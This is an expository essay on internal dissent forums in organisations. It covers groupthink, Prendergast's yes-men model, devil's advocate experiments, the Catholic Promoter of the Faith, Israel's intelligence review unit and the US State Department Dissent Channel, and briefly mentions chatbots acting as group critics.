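# Internal dissent and review forums: how organisations host them, why they close and what lets them last

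## What an internal dissent forum is

An internal dissent forum is a standing body, process or meeting inside an organisation where staff or invited reviewers can disagree with the organisation's decisions and get a hearing. The organisation, called the *host*, sets up the forum, pays for it and can usually close it.

One kind of forum, the *dissent channel*, carries written messages to senior officials. For example, the US State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) reserved the department's Dissent Channel for disagreements over substantive foreign policy. In another kind, the *review body*, members examine a decision, or the evidence for it, and give a judgement. Some hosts combine the two, so that a written objection starts a panel review.

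In all of these forums, the host pays the members, chooses them (or chooses whoever does) and can dismiss them, yet their job is to tell the host that it is wrong. Listening to them can visibly delay a launch or embarrass a senior manager in front of junior staff, whereas the benefit is usually a mistake that never happens, so nobody sees it. Managers who sincerely wanted criticism when they founded the forum may therefore, after a few delays, come to see it mainly as a burden.

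### Complaints, whistleblowing and regulators

Most disagreement at work never reaches a forum and doesn't need to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects employees to raise differing views routinely with their immediate supervisor, and offers formal routes for when talking fails. A supervisor can drop an ordinary complaint without anyone else learning of it. A forum lets the employee take the objection past that supervisor, by a route that existed before the disagreement began. One of the NRC's routes, the Differing Professional Opinion Program, covers disagreement with an established staff view, a management decision or an agency practice (NRC, 2015).

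Whistleblowing differs in its subject. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) defines it as disclosure by current or former members of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. On their account, a member who merely dislikes a decision that the organisation has every right to make is engaged in another form of dissidence, which is the kind that dissent forums mainly handle. Scholars disagree about whether a report to someone inside the organisation counts as whistleblowing. Near and Miceli say it does, so an employee who takes a forged test certificate to an internal panel would be a whistleblower using a forum. Whistleblowing to outsiders is easier to distinguish from using a forum, because the host has no control over what a journalist or a legislator does next.

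The boundary can take years to settle. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) recounts that early users of the State Department's channel also used it to report waste and fraud, before an inspector general and whistleblower laws gave them other ways to do so.

An outside regulator also hears from employees, but the employer cannot close it. The NRC has this role too. People can bring it allegations about the nuclear firms it oversees, and its staff must protect the identities of those who do where possible, because employers may retaliate. A power company can argue with the NRC but cannot dissolve it or choose its investigators. A dissent forum lacks this independence, but it can have members who know the work from the inside and hear of a decision while there is still time to change it.

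### Why hosts want dissent, and why they blunt it

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who see an organisation going wrong can leave it (*exit*) or stay and try to change it (*voice*). *Loyalty* is the attachment that makes them put off leaving, which gives voice a chance to work. Voice carries more weight when the speaker could credibly leave, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman had noticed this with the Nigerian railways. Once shippers could switch to lorries, the railways lost the customers who would have complained the most, and service stayed poor.

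For an employee, exit means resigning and voice means objecting from within. A dissent forum makes voice easier, which helps a host that would rather hear bad news from its engineers while they still work there than when they resign. But a forum can also keep unhappy people in their jobs, objecting through the proper route to no effect. Hirschman could have given this more thought. Public Books' *Listen Closely*, which looks back at his book after fifty years, notes that he assumed governments and firms would heed what they heard.

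The psychologist Irving Janis was interested in people who never object. In a 1971 magazine article he introduced the term *groupthink* for the way people think when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. He developed the idea in a book the next year. *Groupthink* starts from decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a failed landing in Cuba by exiles whom the CIA had organised. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, objected strongly to the plan in a memorandum but said almost nothing in the meetings. When the president's brother Robert heard of Schlesinger's doubts, he took him aside at a party and told him to stop pushing them.

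In groupthink, as Janis described it, members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts without intending to, because they have adopted the group's norms as their own. They are less afraid of punishment than other people, because they are secure in one another's good opinion. If so, a rule against punishing dissenters does nothing for a group whose members haven't noticed that they disagree. Such a group needs a way to bring objections out, and Janis proposed nine, including having separate groups work on the same question under different leaders and holding a "second-chance" meeting for leftover doubts. He acknowledged their drawbacks, including slow debate in a crisis and a greater risk of leaks.

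He also described how President Johnson's circle treated doubters during the Vietnam War. The group welcomed a dissenter as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and did not challenge its basic assumptions. Johnson greeted one such adviser, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." On this account, the president heard dissent every week and it caused him no difficulty.

Janis developed his theory of groupthink by starting with fiascos and looking for their symptoms, with two successes for contrast. This method cannot show how many groups have the same symptoms and still decide well. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, objects that textbooks and the press present the idea as established fact when it is a theory. Janis's observation that silence in a meeting is poor evidence of agreement is safer to rely on, because the Schlesinger case alone supports it.

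Groupthink explains why a host might need a forum. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offer a reason why it might want one that does very little. Writing about organisations in general, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that society comes to expect any proper organisation to have certain offices and procedures. An organisation without them looks negligent to courts, insurers and investors, so managers adopt them, and the organisation is rewarded for having them whether or not they work. Their examples include safety departments and economic forecasts that help to justify a company's plans although perhaps nobody reads them.

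Real inspection would then be a threat, because it would reveal the gap between the formal structure and the work. So managers let the two drift apart, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*, and inspection becomes ceremonial. Decades later, Peter Dahler-Larsen took up the idea in the *Epilogue for The Evaluation Society*, arguing that organisations are under more pressure to carry out evaluations than to do them well.

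On this account, where staff, regulators and newspapers expect a dissent forum, its host has good reason to keep it but less reason to let it examine anything closely. Meyer and Rowan also remark that an organisation that lacks the expected structures strengthens its internal dissidents, which suggests that a forum may weaken them merely by existing. Their paper offers propositions to test but no data of its own. They expected this decoupling of structure from practice mostly where outsiders find the product hard to judge, as with schools, and less where customers can inspect the goods. They did not consider it fraud, because they thought the people involved mostly act in good faith and try to make things work.

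### The working parts

A forum has seven parts. Its founders settle every one of them, sometimes by forgetting about it.

- Who argues. A *genuine dissenter* argues against a decision because they think it wrong. An *assigned critic* is a person or unit with orders to argue the other side, whatever they believe.
- Entry: where an objection goes, in what form, and how early.
- Hearing: who weighs the objection, and whether the host has a *duty to reply*, meaning a rule that it must answer in writing, often by a deadline.
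- Access to information: what members may read, and whom they may question.
- Power. *Advisory power* is the right to be heard, with the decision left to someone else. *Blocking power* is the right to stop or delay a decision until someone has settled the objection.
- Protection of members from *reprisal*, which is harm done to a person at work for having dissented. Reprisal, or the rumour of it, produces a *chilling effect*: silence among staff who expect it, whether or not it occurs.
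- Protection of the forum: whatever stops the host from abolishing it, starving it or filling it with friends.

An invented case shows how they fit together. A company that makes lifts switches to a cheaper brake lining, and one of its engineers, Tarrant, thinks this is a mistake. In her test the lining lost 0.9 mm of its 4 mm over 200,000 stops. At that average rate it would last about 890,000 stops, and a busy lift makes some 730,000 in the two years before its first inspection, so the lining passes. But 0.39 mm of the loss came in the last 50,000 stops. If wear continues at the later rate, the lining will wear through at about 600,000 stops, roughly four months before the inspection.

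She may never raise her objection. She may be a contractor, and the forum may admit only employees. The company may have an assigned critic who has already raised a generic concern about suppliers, so everyone at the release meeting feels that the other side has been heard. Or the meeting may be friendly and the schedule tight, and she decides that she has probably misread the curve.

If she does write it down, the form might go to her own manager, who rules that her objection concerns purchasing and so falls outside the forum's scope. Or the forum might accept objections only to final decisions, and the linings would already be in the warehouse by the time this one was final.

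If the forum accepts Tarrant's objection, it may go to a panel chaired by the director who chose the lining, or to an inbox with no panel behind it. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, examined channels in six US agencies. Some offered only a way to report dissent, while others also offered a way to resolve it. If the forum has no duty to reply, Tarrant may never learn which kind she has written to.

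The panel's decision also depends on what evidence it can see. Tarrant has the full wear record because she ran the test, but the panel may get only the summary sheet. The sheet gives one figure, 0.9 mm in 200,000 stops, and judged by that figure alone, she is wrong. Fair-minded reviewers would turn her down, and the minutes would show a careful hearing.

Suppose they do see the record and agree with her. If they have only advisory power, they write to the vice-president in charge, who thanks them but ships the lifts because the customer's building opens in May. If they have blocking power, they can hold the shipment until someone runs a longer test. Blocking power can also fail, for instance if the vice-president may waive the block in an emergency and also decides what counts as an emergency.

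A sound objection can already be lost in five places. If each part worked nine times in ten and failed independently of the others, only about 59 per cent of sound objections would get through (0.9⁵). That figure is only illustrative, because real failures probably cluster. A host that picks a compliant chair is likely to share too few documents too. But a forum can still lose many sound objections even when each part works fairly well.

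The two remaining parts mostly affect later objections. Tarrant reads in her appraisal that winter that she struggles to see the wider picture, and she does not get the project she wanted. The appraisal may be fair, but her colleagues conclude that she was punished for objecting, and the following year the panel receives no objections. Or the panel wins and the shipment waits six weeks, but at the next reorganisation the panel's work moves into the quality department, which reports to the vice-president.

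### Three outcomes

Over time, a forum ends up in one of three conditions. The host may close it, either by abolishing it or by no longer calling meetings. It may reach *survival in name only*, where it still exists but no longer affects decisions. Or it may survive with effect. A forum can be effective even when the dissenters lose, since many objections are mistaken and a good forum will reject those. It can also be effective when the dissenters are right but win only part of what they asked for. If the vice-president ships the lifts but moves the first inspection from two years to one, when nearly half the lining should be left, the forum has done its job even though Tarrant lost the argument over the lining.

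A forum's lifespan is easy to look up but is a poor measure of its quality. On Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, a forum that changes nothing should last very well, because it costs little, offends nobody and gives the host something to show visitors. A forum that stops shipments makes enemies of people who control budgets. A list of the oldest forums may therefore include many that changed nothing, while some of the best closed early. Others closed because they had finished the job they were set up to do.

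Evidence on what dissent forums change is patchy. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent channel had altered a policy or prompted serious reconsideration, and many federal employees called the channels a waste of time. These channels often keep messages confidential, so both successes and failures may be hidden. A forum can also work without a recorded success if managers prepare their decisions more carefully because they expect a challenge.

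Counting objections does not settle it either. An empty inbox may mean that supervisors resolve disputes well, that staff are afraid, or that staff see no point in objecting. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees about reporting wrongdoing, in which about 80 per cent of respondents put the prospect of getting results among their two most important considerations, and about 40 per cent chose protection from retaliation. The survey concerned wrongdoing rather than policy disagreements, and people do not always know what motivates them, but the answers suggest that a host can drive people away from a forum just by never acting on their objections, even if it punishes nobody.

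## Assigned critics and genuine dissenters

A host that gets no objections from volunteers can assign someone to object. This is easy to arrange, and it seems to remove the risk of reprisal, since nobody can fairly resent a person who argues on instructions. But it is worth doing only if organised disagreement improves decisions even when the critic doesn't mean it. Economists have modelled why sincere disagreement is scarce and when a firm gains from it. Psychologists have tested assigned and sincere critics on several thousand students and a few hundred managers. The Catholic Church and Israeli military intelligence have each kept assigned critics in office for decades.

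### Why employees agree with their managers

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why workers agree with their managers without assuming that anyone is timid. A firm wants a worker to put effort into finding something out. It cannot observe the truth, so it compares the worker's report with what the manager has found and pays more when the two are close. This motivates the worker, because two people who study the same thing carefully tend to reach similar answers. It also gives the worker a reason to guess what the manager thinks.

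Suppose, to simplify, that all errors follow the usual bell curve and nobody has any other information. The report that will on average land closest to the manager's view is then:

report = (1 − λ) × the worker's own finding + λ × the worker's impression of the manager's view

λ = (a + b) / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the variance (the typical squared error) of the worker's finding, *b* that of the manager's finding, and *c* that of the worker's impression of what the manager thinks. If the worker has no idea of the manager's view, *c* is very large, λ is close to zero and the report is honest. If the worker knows the view exactly, *c* is zero, λ is one, and the worker simply reports the manager's own opinion.

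Tarrant, for example, expects the brake lining to last 600,000 stops and gathers that her director expects 890,000. If the three variances are equal, λ is two-thirds and the report that pays her most is about 793,000. At that figure the lining would last past its first inspection, though she privately expects it to wear out before then. Nobody has threatened her, and she could probably defend the number.

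Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and accept less effort in exchange for honesty. He also expected firms with this problem to centralise their decisions more. Ewerhart and Schmitz reject the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports. Their correction to the theory is fair, but an annual appraisal in which a manager grades a subordinate's judgement looks much more like Prendergast's case than theirs.

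Under the formula, leaders can raise *c* simply by keeping their preferences to themselves at the start of a discussion, which Janis had already recommended for other reasons. A forum can also raise *c* if the people who judge an objection do not write the objector's appraisal, and if she cannot easily guess what they think.

### When a firm gains from disagreement

*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation with a decision maker, who has information and picks a project, and an implementer, who carries it out. When the two prefer different projects, the decision maker has more reason to follow the evidence, and the implementer has more reason to believe that she did. The drawback is that the implementer sometimes has to work on a project he dislikes, and then works less hard.

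An example simpler than their model shows the trade-off. A director must choose between two brake designs, A and B, which are equally likely to be the right one. Her evidence points to the right one with probability *p*. The design succeeds only if it is right and the workshop foreman makes a real effort. The probability that he makes that effort is his confidence in the choice multiplied by his liking for the design. His liking is 0.8 for his favourite and 0.4 for the other. The director values success with A at 2 and success with B at 1.

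Suppose the evidence favours B. If the foreman trusts her to follow evidence, he is equally confident in either choice, so his confidence cancels out, and she will pick B only if:

*p* × (his liking for B) × (her value for B) > (1 − *p*) × (his liking for A) × (her value for A)

Let *p* be 0.7. If the foreman also prefers A, the left side is 0.7 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.28 and the right side is 0.3 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.48, so she picks A whatever the evidence. The foreman knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and his confidence is only 0.5. He makes an effort 40 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.8), and the design succeeds 20 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.4).

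If her foreman prefers B instead, the left side becomes 0.56 and the right side 0.24, so she follows the evidence. His confidence in her choice rises to 0.7. He makes an effort 28 per cent of the time on A and 56 per cent on B, or 42 per cent on average, and the design succeeds 29 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.42). He hardly works harder than the agreeable foreman, so nearly all of the gain comes from choosing the right design more often.

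The gain depends on how good the evidence is. When *p* is 0.55, the pair with the contrary foreman succeeds 18 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the pair with the agreeable one, because the evidence is too weak to make up for the loss of enthusiasm. When *p* is 0.9, the director follows the evidence whoever the foreman is, and both pairs succeed 49 per cent of the time.

The foreman's disagreement influences the director even if he never voices it, because she needs his effort and knows his preferences. A devil's advocate on the staff doesn't influence her in this way, since he would build either design equally willingly. On this reasoning, the firm should hire people who disagree instead of appointing people to pretend. But both models are purely theoretical and assume that people calculate perfectly and know one another's preferences.

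### Devil's advocates in the laboratory

Experiments have generally favoured assigning a critic. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy, in which an assigned critic attacks the favoured plan. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), the analysis found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies over fifty years of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must propose a counter-plan. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies favoured dialectical inquiry. The experimental groups were mostly students, but Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied rising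 middle managers and found that both methods led to better decisions than seeking consensus.

Those studies mostly compare an assigned critic with no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared an assigned critic with a sincere one in experiments she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She seated people in groups of four, behind partitions, and had them discuss a personal injury claim by computer and settle on compensation in bands of $75,000. Every participant favoured a low award and saw two others agree. In some groups the fourth member argued for a high award, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. A computer program supplied all the other members' remarks, so the arguments were the same in both cases.

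Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, so the exercise had apparently helped them persuade themselves.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) had groups of four discuss a management problem for eight rounds. One member of each group was an accomplice who followed a fixed script. In one version she simply disagreed. In the other three, the experimenters had openly asked her to play devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disbelieved her script, or knew that she believed it. The participants then listed as many solutions as they could.

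Groups produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they heard from a dissenter who had not been assigned the role. An assigned advocate who held the same view and used the same words made no significant difference. Nemeth suggests that people don't seriously try to change an advocate's mind, because she has to keep arguing her position whatever they say, and that she shows no courage by speaking. If that is right, a company that appoints its best-known sceptic as official sceptic may make her less effective.

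However, Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions and did not check whether anyone reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that more creative solutions need not be better ones. They add that reading a contrary opinion alone may affect people differently from arguing with the person who holds it.

An earlier experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) did use real discussion groups, with 201 employees and managers as participants. The members of each three-person group either all favoured the same option or split two against one, and some groups also had a devil's advocate. People who have made up their minds tend to look for information that supports their choice. Genuine disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, apparently because it made the members less confident.

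Assigned critics can complement genuine dissenters. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found that groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing course of action when they had both a real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role makes it acceptable for people who already disagree to say so.

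### Groups whose members hold different facts

Psychologists use a task called a *hidden profile* to study cases like Tarrant's, in which one person holds facts that the others lack. Each member of a group gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has, and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling them. In the original study, by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, 83 per cent of groups chose correctly when everyone had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did when the facts were split among members. A meta-analysis of 65 such studies, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden.

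Stasser and Titus found that groups that began in two camps chose correctly less often than groups that began in agreement (12 per cent against 24), although they had expected disagreement to help. Two decades later Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a cleaner design, in which 447 students, in groups of three, chose a pilot for an airline. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad, and the other three candidates each had four good and six bad. But each student received only some of the facts, which showed C with three good points and three bad, and every rival with four good and two bad. The experimenters asked the students for their individual preferences, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

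The analysis covered 135 groups, after some were discarded because of faulty videotapes. All 19 groups that had the full facts from the start chose the right candidate, C. Where the facts were scattered and all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups chose C (7 per cent). Where members disagreed but were all wrong, 12 of 46 did (26 per cent), and where one member of a divided group favoured C, 26 of 42 did (62 per cent). It made no difference whether one person disagreed with two or all three disagreed with each other.

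So a dissenter can help a group even when she is mistaken. The videotapes suggest that this is because divided groups discuss more of the evidence. They talked for 26 minutes on average, against 15 for the unanimous groups, and mentioned 71 per cent of the available facts instead of 54. In one unanimous group, the members mentioned no facts and simply told each other which candidate they preferred, then hired him.

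The evidence that mistaken dissent helps is weaker than the evidence that it helps to have a group member who is right. It comes from a handful of groups, the effect is only just statistically significant, and nearly three-quarters of those groups still chose the wrong pilot. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because the experimenters had to work with the preferences participants already held. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, a lone dissenter in a group of three hardly helped. Five per cent of those groups chose correctly, compared with none of the unanimous groups.

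Later work mostly points the same way, but the effects are small and depend on conditions. Klocke (2007) found that dissent improved decisions in groups he left to themselves. Training groups against their biases led them to discuss more information but did not improve their decisions. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues, in *Group-level integrative complexity*, studied 12 groups of four students in each condition and found that dissent led groups to distinguish more sides of a question. The groups needed to go back over their discussion step by step to bring those sides together.

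The setting may matter less than one would hope. *Quality of group decisions by board members* describes a hidden-profile test with 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Half the groups followed a set discussion procedure. Only a fifth of all groups chose the best option, and the initial majority view strongly influenced the outcome.

Devil's advocacy also helps with this kind of task. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal friction, which may make the chosen solution harder to carry out. Landier and colleagues include this drawback in their model. De Dreu and Weingart likewise warn that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict grows more intense.

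### What strangers cannot show about rank

The students who chose the pilot spent about 100 minutes on the exercise and earned nine euros each. No member could promote another or write an appraisal, so Prendergast's mechanism, in which one person's pay depends on another's opinion, could not operate. The experimenters told the students that one candidate was clearly best, that each of them knew things the others did not, and that the group's task was to find the right answer. Few managers tell a group these things at the start of a meeting.

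Some experiments have included a little hierarchy. Nextgov's *The challenge for bosses* (2013) describes one in which the management researcher Ethan Burris gave teams of four students a supply-chain problem whose facts pointed to a particular solution. Leaders often reacted badly to suggestions that the course they favoured had problems. This matters for all of the results above because, as Fjermestad notes, the experiments on organised conflict leave out leadership.

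Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, randomly assigned one junior and three senior roles in each of 24 four-person groups and added a chatbot as a critic. In one version, the chatbot posted its own objections every eight turns. The mood loosened and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also privately send the chatbot a dissenting message, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which objections came from a person. Juniors participated more in this version but felt less safe and less satisfied, although it was meant to protect them.

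A chatbot is in some ways an ideal devil's advocate because it has no career to risk. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in the role can struggle to argue points they do not believe, and cites a study in which an AI devil's advocate improved group decisions under the right conditions. But a chatbot knows only what it learned in training and what the group tells it, so it cannot offer first-hand evidence as an employee who ran a wear test could.

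Randomly assigned rank also lasts only about an hour, so such an experiment cannot show whether someone who was right is later promoted, or whether colleagues still listen to a devil's advocate in the third year. Every group in the experiment is given a dissenter, whereas in a real organisation dissenters have to be hired and then stay. The Prendergast model suggests that those who stay will have learned to sound more like the boss.

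### The Promoter of the Faith

Evidence on assigned critics who stay in office has to come from institutions. AI developers have begun to appoint such critics. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, for example, looks for faults in the company's own safety work. The Catholic Church did this about 400 years earlier, in 1587, when it made one official responsible for arguing against every proposed saint. His title was Promoter of the Faith, but people called him the devil's advocate. According to Spirituality & Health, he might argue that all of a candidate's miracles were fraudulent. He was one of several checks in a process that could take decades or centuries.

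In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced this courtroom procedure with a historical inquiry. The title survives, but its holder now chairs the theologians who discuss the case and no longer has to argue against it.

The figures that popular accounts often cite as proof of the devil's advocate's effect do not seem to count the same thing. These accounts compare 98 canonisations between 1900 and the reform with nearly 500 under John Paul II. Paul VI canonised 84 people and Pius XII 33, which makes 117, so the 98 presumably counts a group of martyrs as one case. John Paul II's total of 482 counts individuals, including 340 martyrs of Korea, Vietnam and China canonised in three ceremonies. The 220 Korean and Vietnamese martyrs had all been beatified, the stage before sainthood, by 1968, when the devil's advocate still had his old role.

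The number of new saints did rise, but several other factors could have raised it even with the devil's advocate still in place. The same reform cut the usual number of miracles from two to one at each stage and shortened the wait after a candidate's death. John Paul II wanted saints from countries that had few. The economists Robert Barro and Rachel McCleary have linked the pace of saint-making to competition with Protestant churches. Nor would a higher count show that the Church's judgement had got worse. To establish that, one would need to know how many of the new saints the old Promoter would have stopped, and whether he would have been right.

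The Church did hear at least one sincere critic under the new rules. When it was considering Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. One of his objections was that she had wanted to convert people to Catholicism, which the Church was unlikely to count against her. It found his argument irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that he still improved its scrutiny of the evidence. Hitchens had the conviction that she looks for, but he appeared in only one case, by invitation. The Promoter had objected in every case, by right and without needing to be well known.

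### Israel's review unit

Israel created its version after an intelligence failure in October 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli military intelligence still believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons. Analysts had explained away the troops massing on the border. After the war, the intelligence directorate set up a small review unit to argue against the directorate's assessments. The unit's nickname is *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly that the opposite is more likely.

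Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, wrote in a 2007 Brookings Institution paper that the unit had experienced officers whom the other analysts respected, and that it sent its memos straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers. It also wrote papers on sudden, unexpected changes for the worse. This is about as good a design for an assigned critic as any, since its members could see the evidence and a sceptical middle manager could not hold back what they wrote.

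On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and again took Israel by surprise. Israeli press later reported that the head of the review unit had circulated warnings in the preceding weeks that disputed the accepted view of Hamas as deterred. Senior officers reportedly received them but kept to the accepted view. These reports deserve some caution, because after a disaster people look for the memo that predicted it, and a unit whose job is to argue the opposite will usually have written one. Its readers also know this, and may have treated the September warnings as routine.

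The directorate also had a genuine dissenter. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that a veteran analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit had warned that July, three months before the attack, about a day-long Hamas exercise that closely resembled an attack plan Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and he did not change his mind when she argued back in writing.

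## How a disagreement enters and gets an answer: the US State Department

The Israeli analyst had to make her case to the colonel whose judgement she disputed, and he had the last word. A junior American diplomat in her position could bypass his superiors and write to the Secretary of State, and an official in Washington would have to reply. The State Department adopted this duty to reply in the early 1970s for its Dissent Channel. It already had the Secretary's Open Forum, a discussion body whose members could argue for anything but had no right to an answer. The two forums had the same host and staff, so comparing them offers a small test of how much a duty to reply matters.

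### Two forums from the Vietnam years

In the 1950s, under pressure from Senator Joseph McCarthy and his supporters, the department fired or sidelined hundreds of employees, many of them for their opinions. Harry Kopp, a retired diplomat writing in 2017, blames that purge for a habit of self-censorship in the Foreign Service, the career diplomatic corps. The habit lasted into the Vietnam War. Lars Hydle, a young officer at the Saigon embassy in 1967, remembered his superiors reworking reports to make the South Vietnamese government look better than it was. The Foreign Service lost 266 officers, most of them junior, to resignation in 1968.

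Secretary of State Dean Rusk formalised the Open Forum in 1967. It was a volunteer association of younger officers whose job, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), was to bring new or alternative views into the policy debate. Employees elected its chair. The Forum invited speakers and published a classified quarterly of policy ideas.

In 1970 about 250 employees, some 50 of them Foreign Service officers, signed a statement to Secretary William Rogers opposing US military action in Cambodia, and it reached the press. President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night and demanded that the department fire the signers. The official put him off. That year the department was also carrying out a large management reform, and one of its 500-odd recommendations was to let officers submit dissenting statements. A bulletin of February 1971 gave them this right without explaining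 who could dissent, to whom, or what would happen next.

The consulate in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, used the Dissent Channel two months later. Its staff sent a telegram protesting that Washington would not condemn the Pakistani army's killing of Bengalis, and the consul general, Archer Blood, added a note endorsing it. He did not know that Nixon was using Pakistan as a go-between in his secret approach to China. US policy stayed the same and the department recalled Blood, whose career never recovered.

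The department issued its first instructions for sending a dissent in November 1971. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the Open Forum's chair objected that they did not oblige anyone to act, and the Forum asked for an office that would pass each dissent to a few senior officials and respond to the dissent's recommendations. In April 1972 the department officially created the Dissent Channel and gave this job to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary's in-house think tank. The duty to reply was therefore partly the Open Forum's idea, although the Forum never had such a duty of its own.

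### The path of a message

The rules below come from *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's manual. The main ones were still in force when the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) described them.

Any US citizen employed by the department or by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) may submit a dissent, but contractors, retirees and foreign nationals may not. This excludes most of the workforce. In 2017 the department had about 13,800 Foreign Service employees and 11,200 civil servants, but 50,400 locally employed staff at its posts abroad. Most of these local staff were presumably citizens of the host country, and they often know it best.

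A message must concern substantive foreign policy, and the author should have tried the ordinary routes first. About 50 of the first 200 messages, though, dealt with general topics such as housing allowances, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The 1998 revision excluded such subjects. Policy Planning, which must reply to qualifying messages, also decides which ones qualify and may reject the rest. Authors can ask the office for confidential advice beforehand.

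The dissenter writes a telegram or memorandum with the words "Dissent Channel" in the subject line. Supervisors need not see it. At an embassy, the ambassador must authorise its prompt transmission, but doing so does not imply agreement. The channel's most useful feature is that staff can send a view the ambassador doesn't share, because an embassy's ordinary cables go out in the ambassador's name. A senior member of Policy Planning told the journalist Kai Bird, in *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984), that an embassy could have only one assessment and that he would not want it otherwise. Some ambassadors were less strict, including Thomas Boyatt, who routinely cleared cables he disagreed with and added a paragraph stating his disagreement.

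Policy Planning then sends copies to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, the department's Executive Secretary and the chair of the Open Forum. The author may ask for more or fewer readers. Colleagues who work on the same country do not normally see the message, and staff who disclose its contents or its author's name face discipline.

The director of Policy Planning must acknowledge a dissent message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The Open Forum's chair clears the reply. Salman Ahmed, who directed Policy Planning from 2021, told congressional investigators that his career deputy usually received a message first, and that whoever on the staff covered the region concerned worked on it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Interview of Salman Ahmed*, 2024).

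Twelve weeks can be too long to wait for a reply in a crisis. In 1981 an officer at a US consulate in Poland used the channel to predict that the government would soon impose martial law. General Jaruzelski imposed it shortly afterwards, and the department never replied. An officer familiar with the case asked Bird what the department could have done, other than praise the man and tell him he was right.

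The rules define reprisal more precisely than anything else. Supervisors may not mention a dissent unfavourably in an appraisal or mark an employee down for the opinions the dissent expresses. The inspector general investigates complaints, and penalties for offenders range from a letter of reprimand to dismissal and, rarely, prosecution. An employee who gets a bad appraisal for dissenting can also file a grievance.

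In the 1970s Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, doubted that communists controlled the Australian unions, and his embassy disagreed. In early 1977 the ambassador held up Purcell's annual report for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it tendentious. Purcell began sending his reports through the Dissent Channel instead. He received the lowest rating of his career, and a new ambassador asked Washington to transfer him. Purcell took early retirement at the end of the year. In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that his superiors had penalised him for using the channel and ordered the ratings removed from his file. It refused to reprimand the two ambassadors because they were political appointees and had no personnel files to put a reprimand in.

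The protection worked about as well as an after-the-fact remedy can, but Purcell still lost his career. Other officers could conclude that dissent might end theirs too. A consular officer recounts in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that he asked previous winners of dissent awards for advice, and one told him, "If I were you, I probably wouldn't do it."

### How many people write

Few employees use the Dissent Channel. According to The Foreign Service Journal, they sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017. The department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and civil service employees in 2017, so that is about one message a year for every 2,800 employees. Published histories differ slightly on the number sent in 1977, the busiest year, giving 28, 30 or 33. The averages below come from the yearly and presidential totals that The Foreign Service Journal printed in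 2011.

| Period | Messages | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1980 (Carter) | 75 | 18.8 |
| 1981–1992 (Reagan and George H. W. Bush) | 84 | 7.0 |
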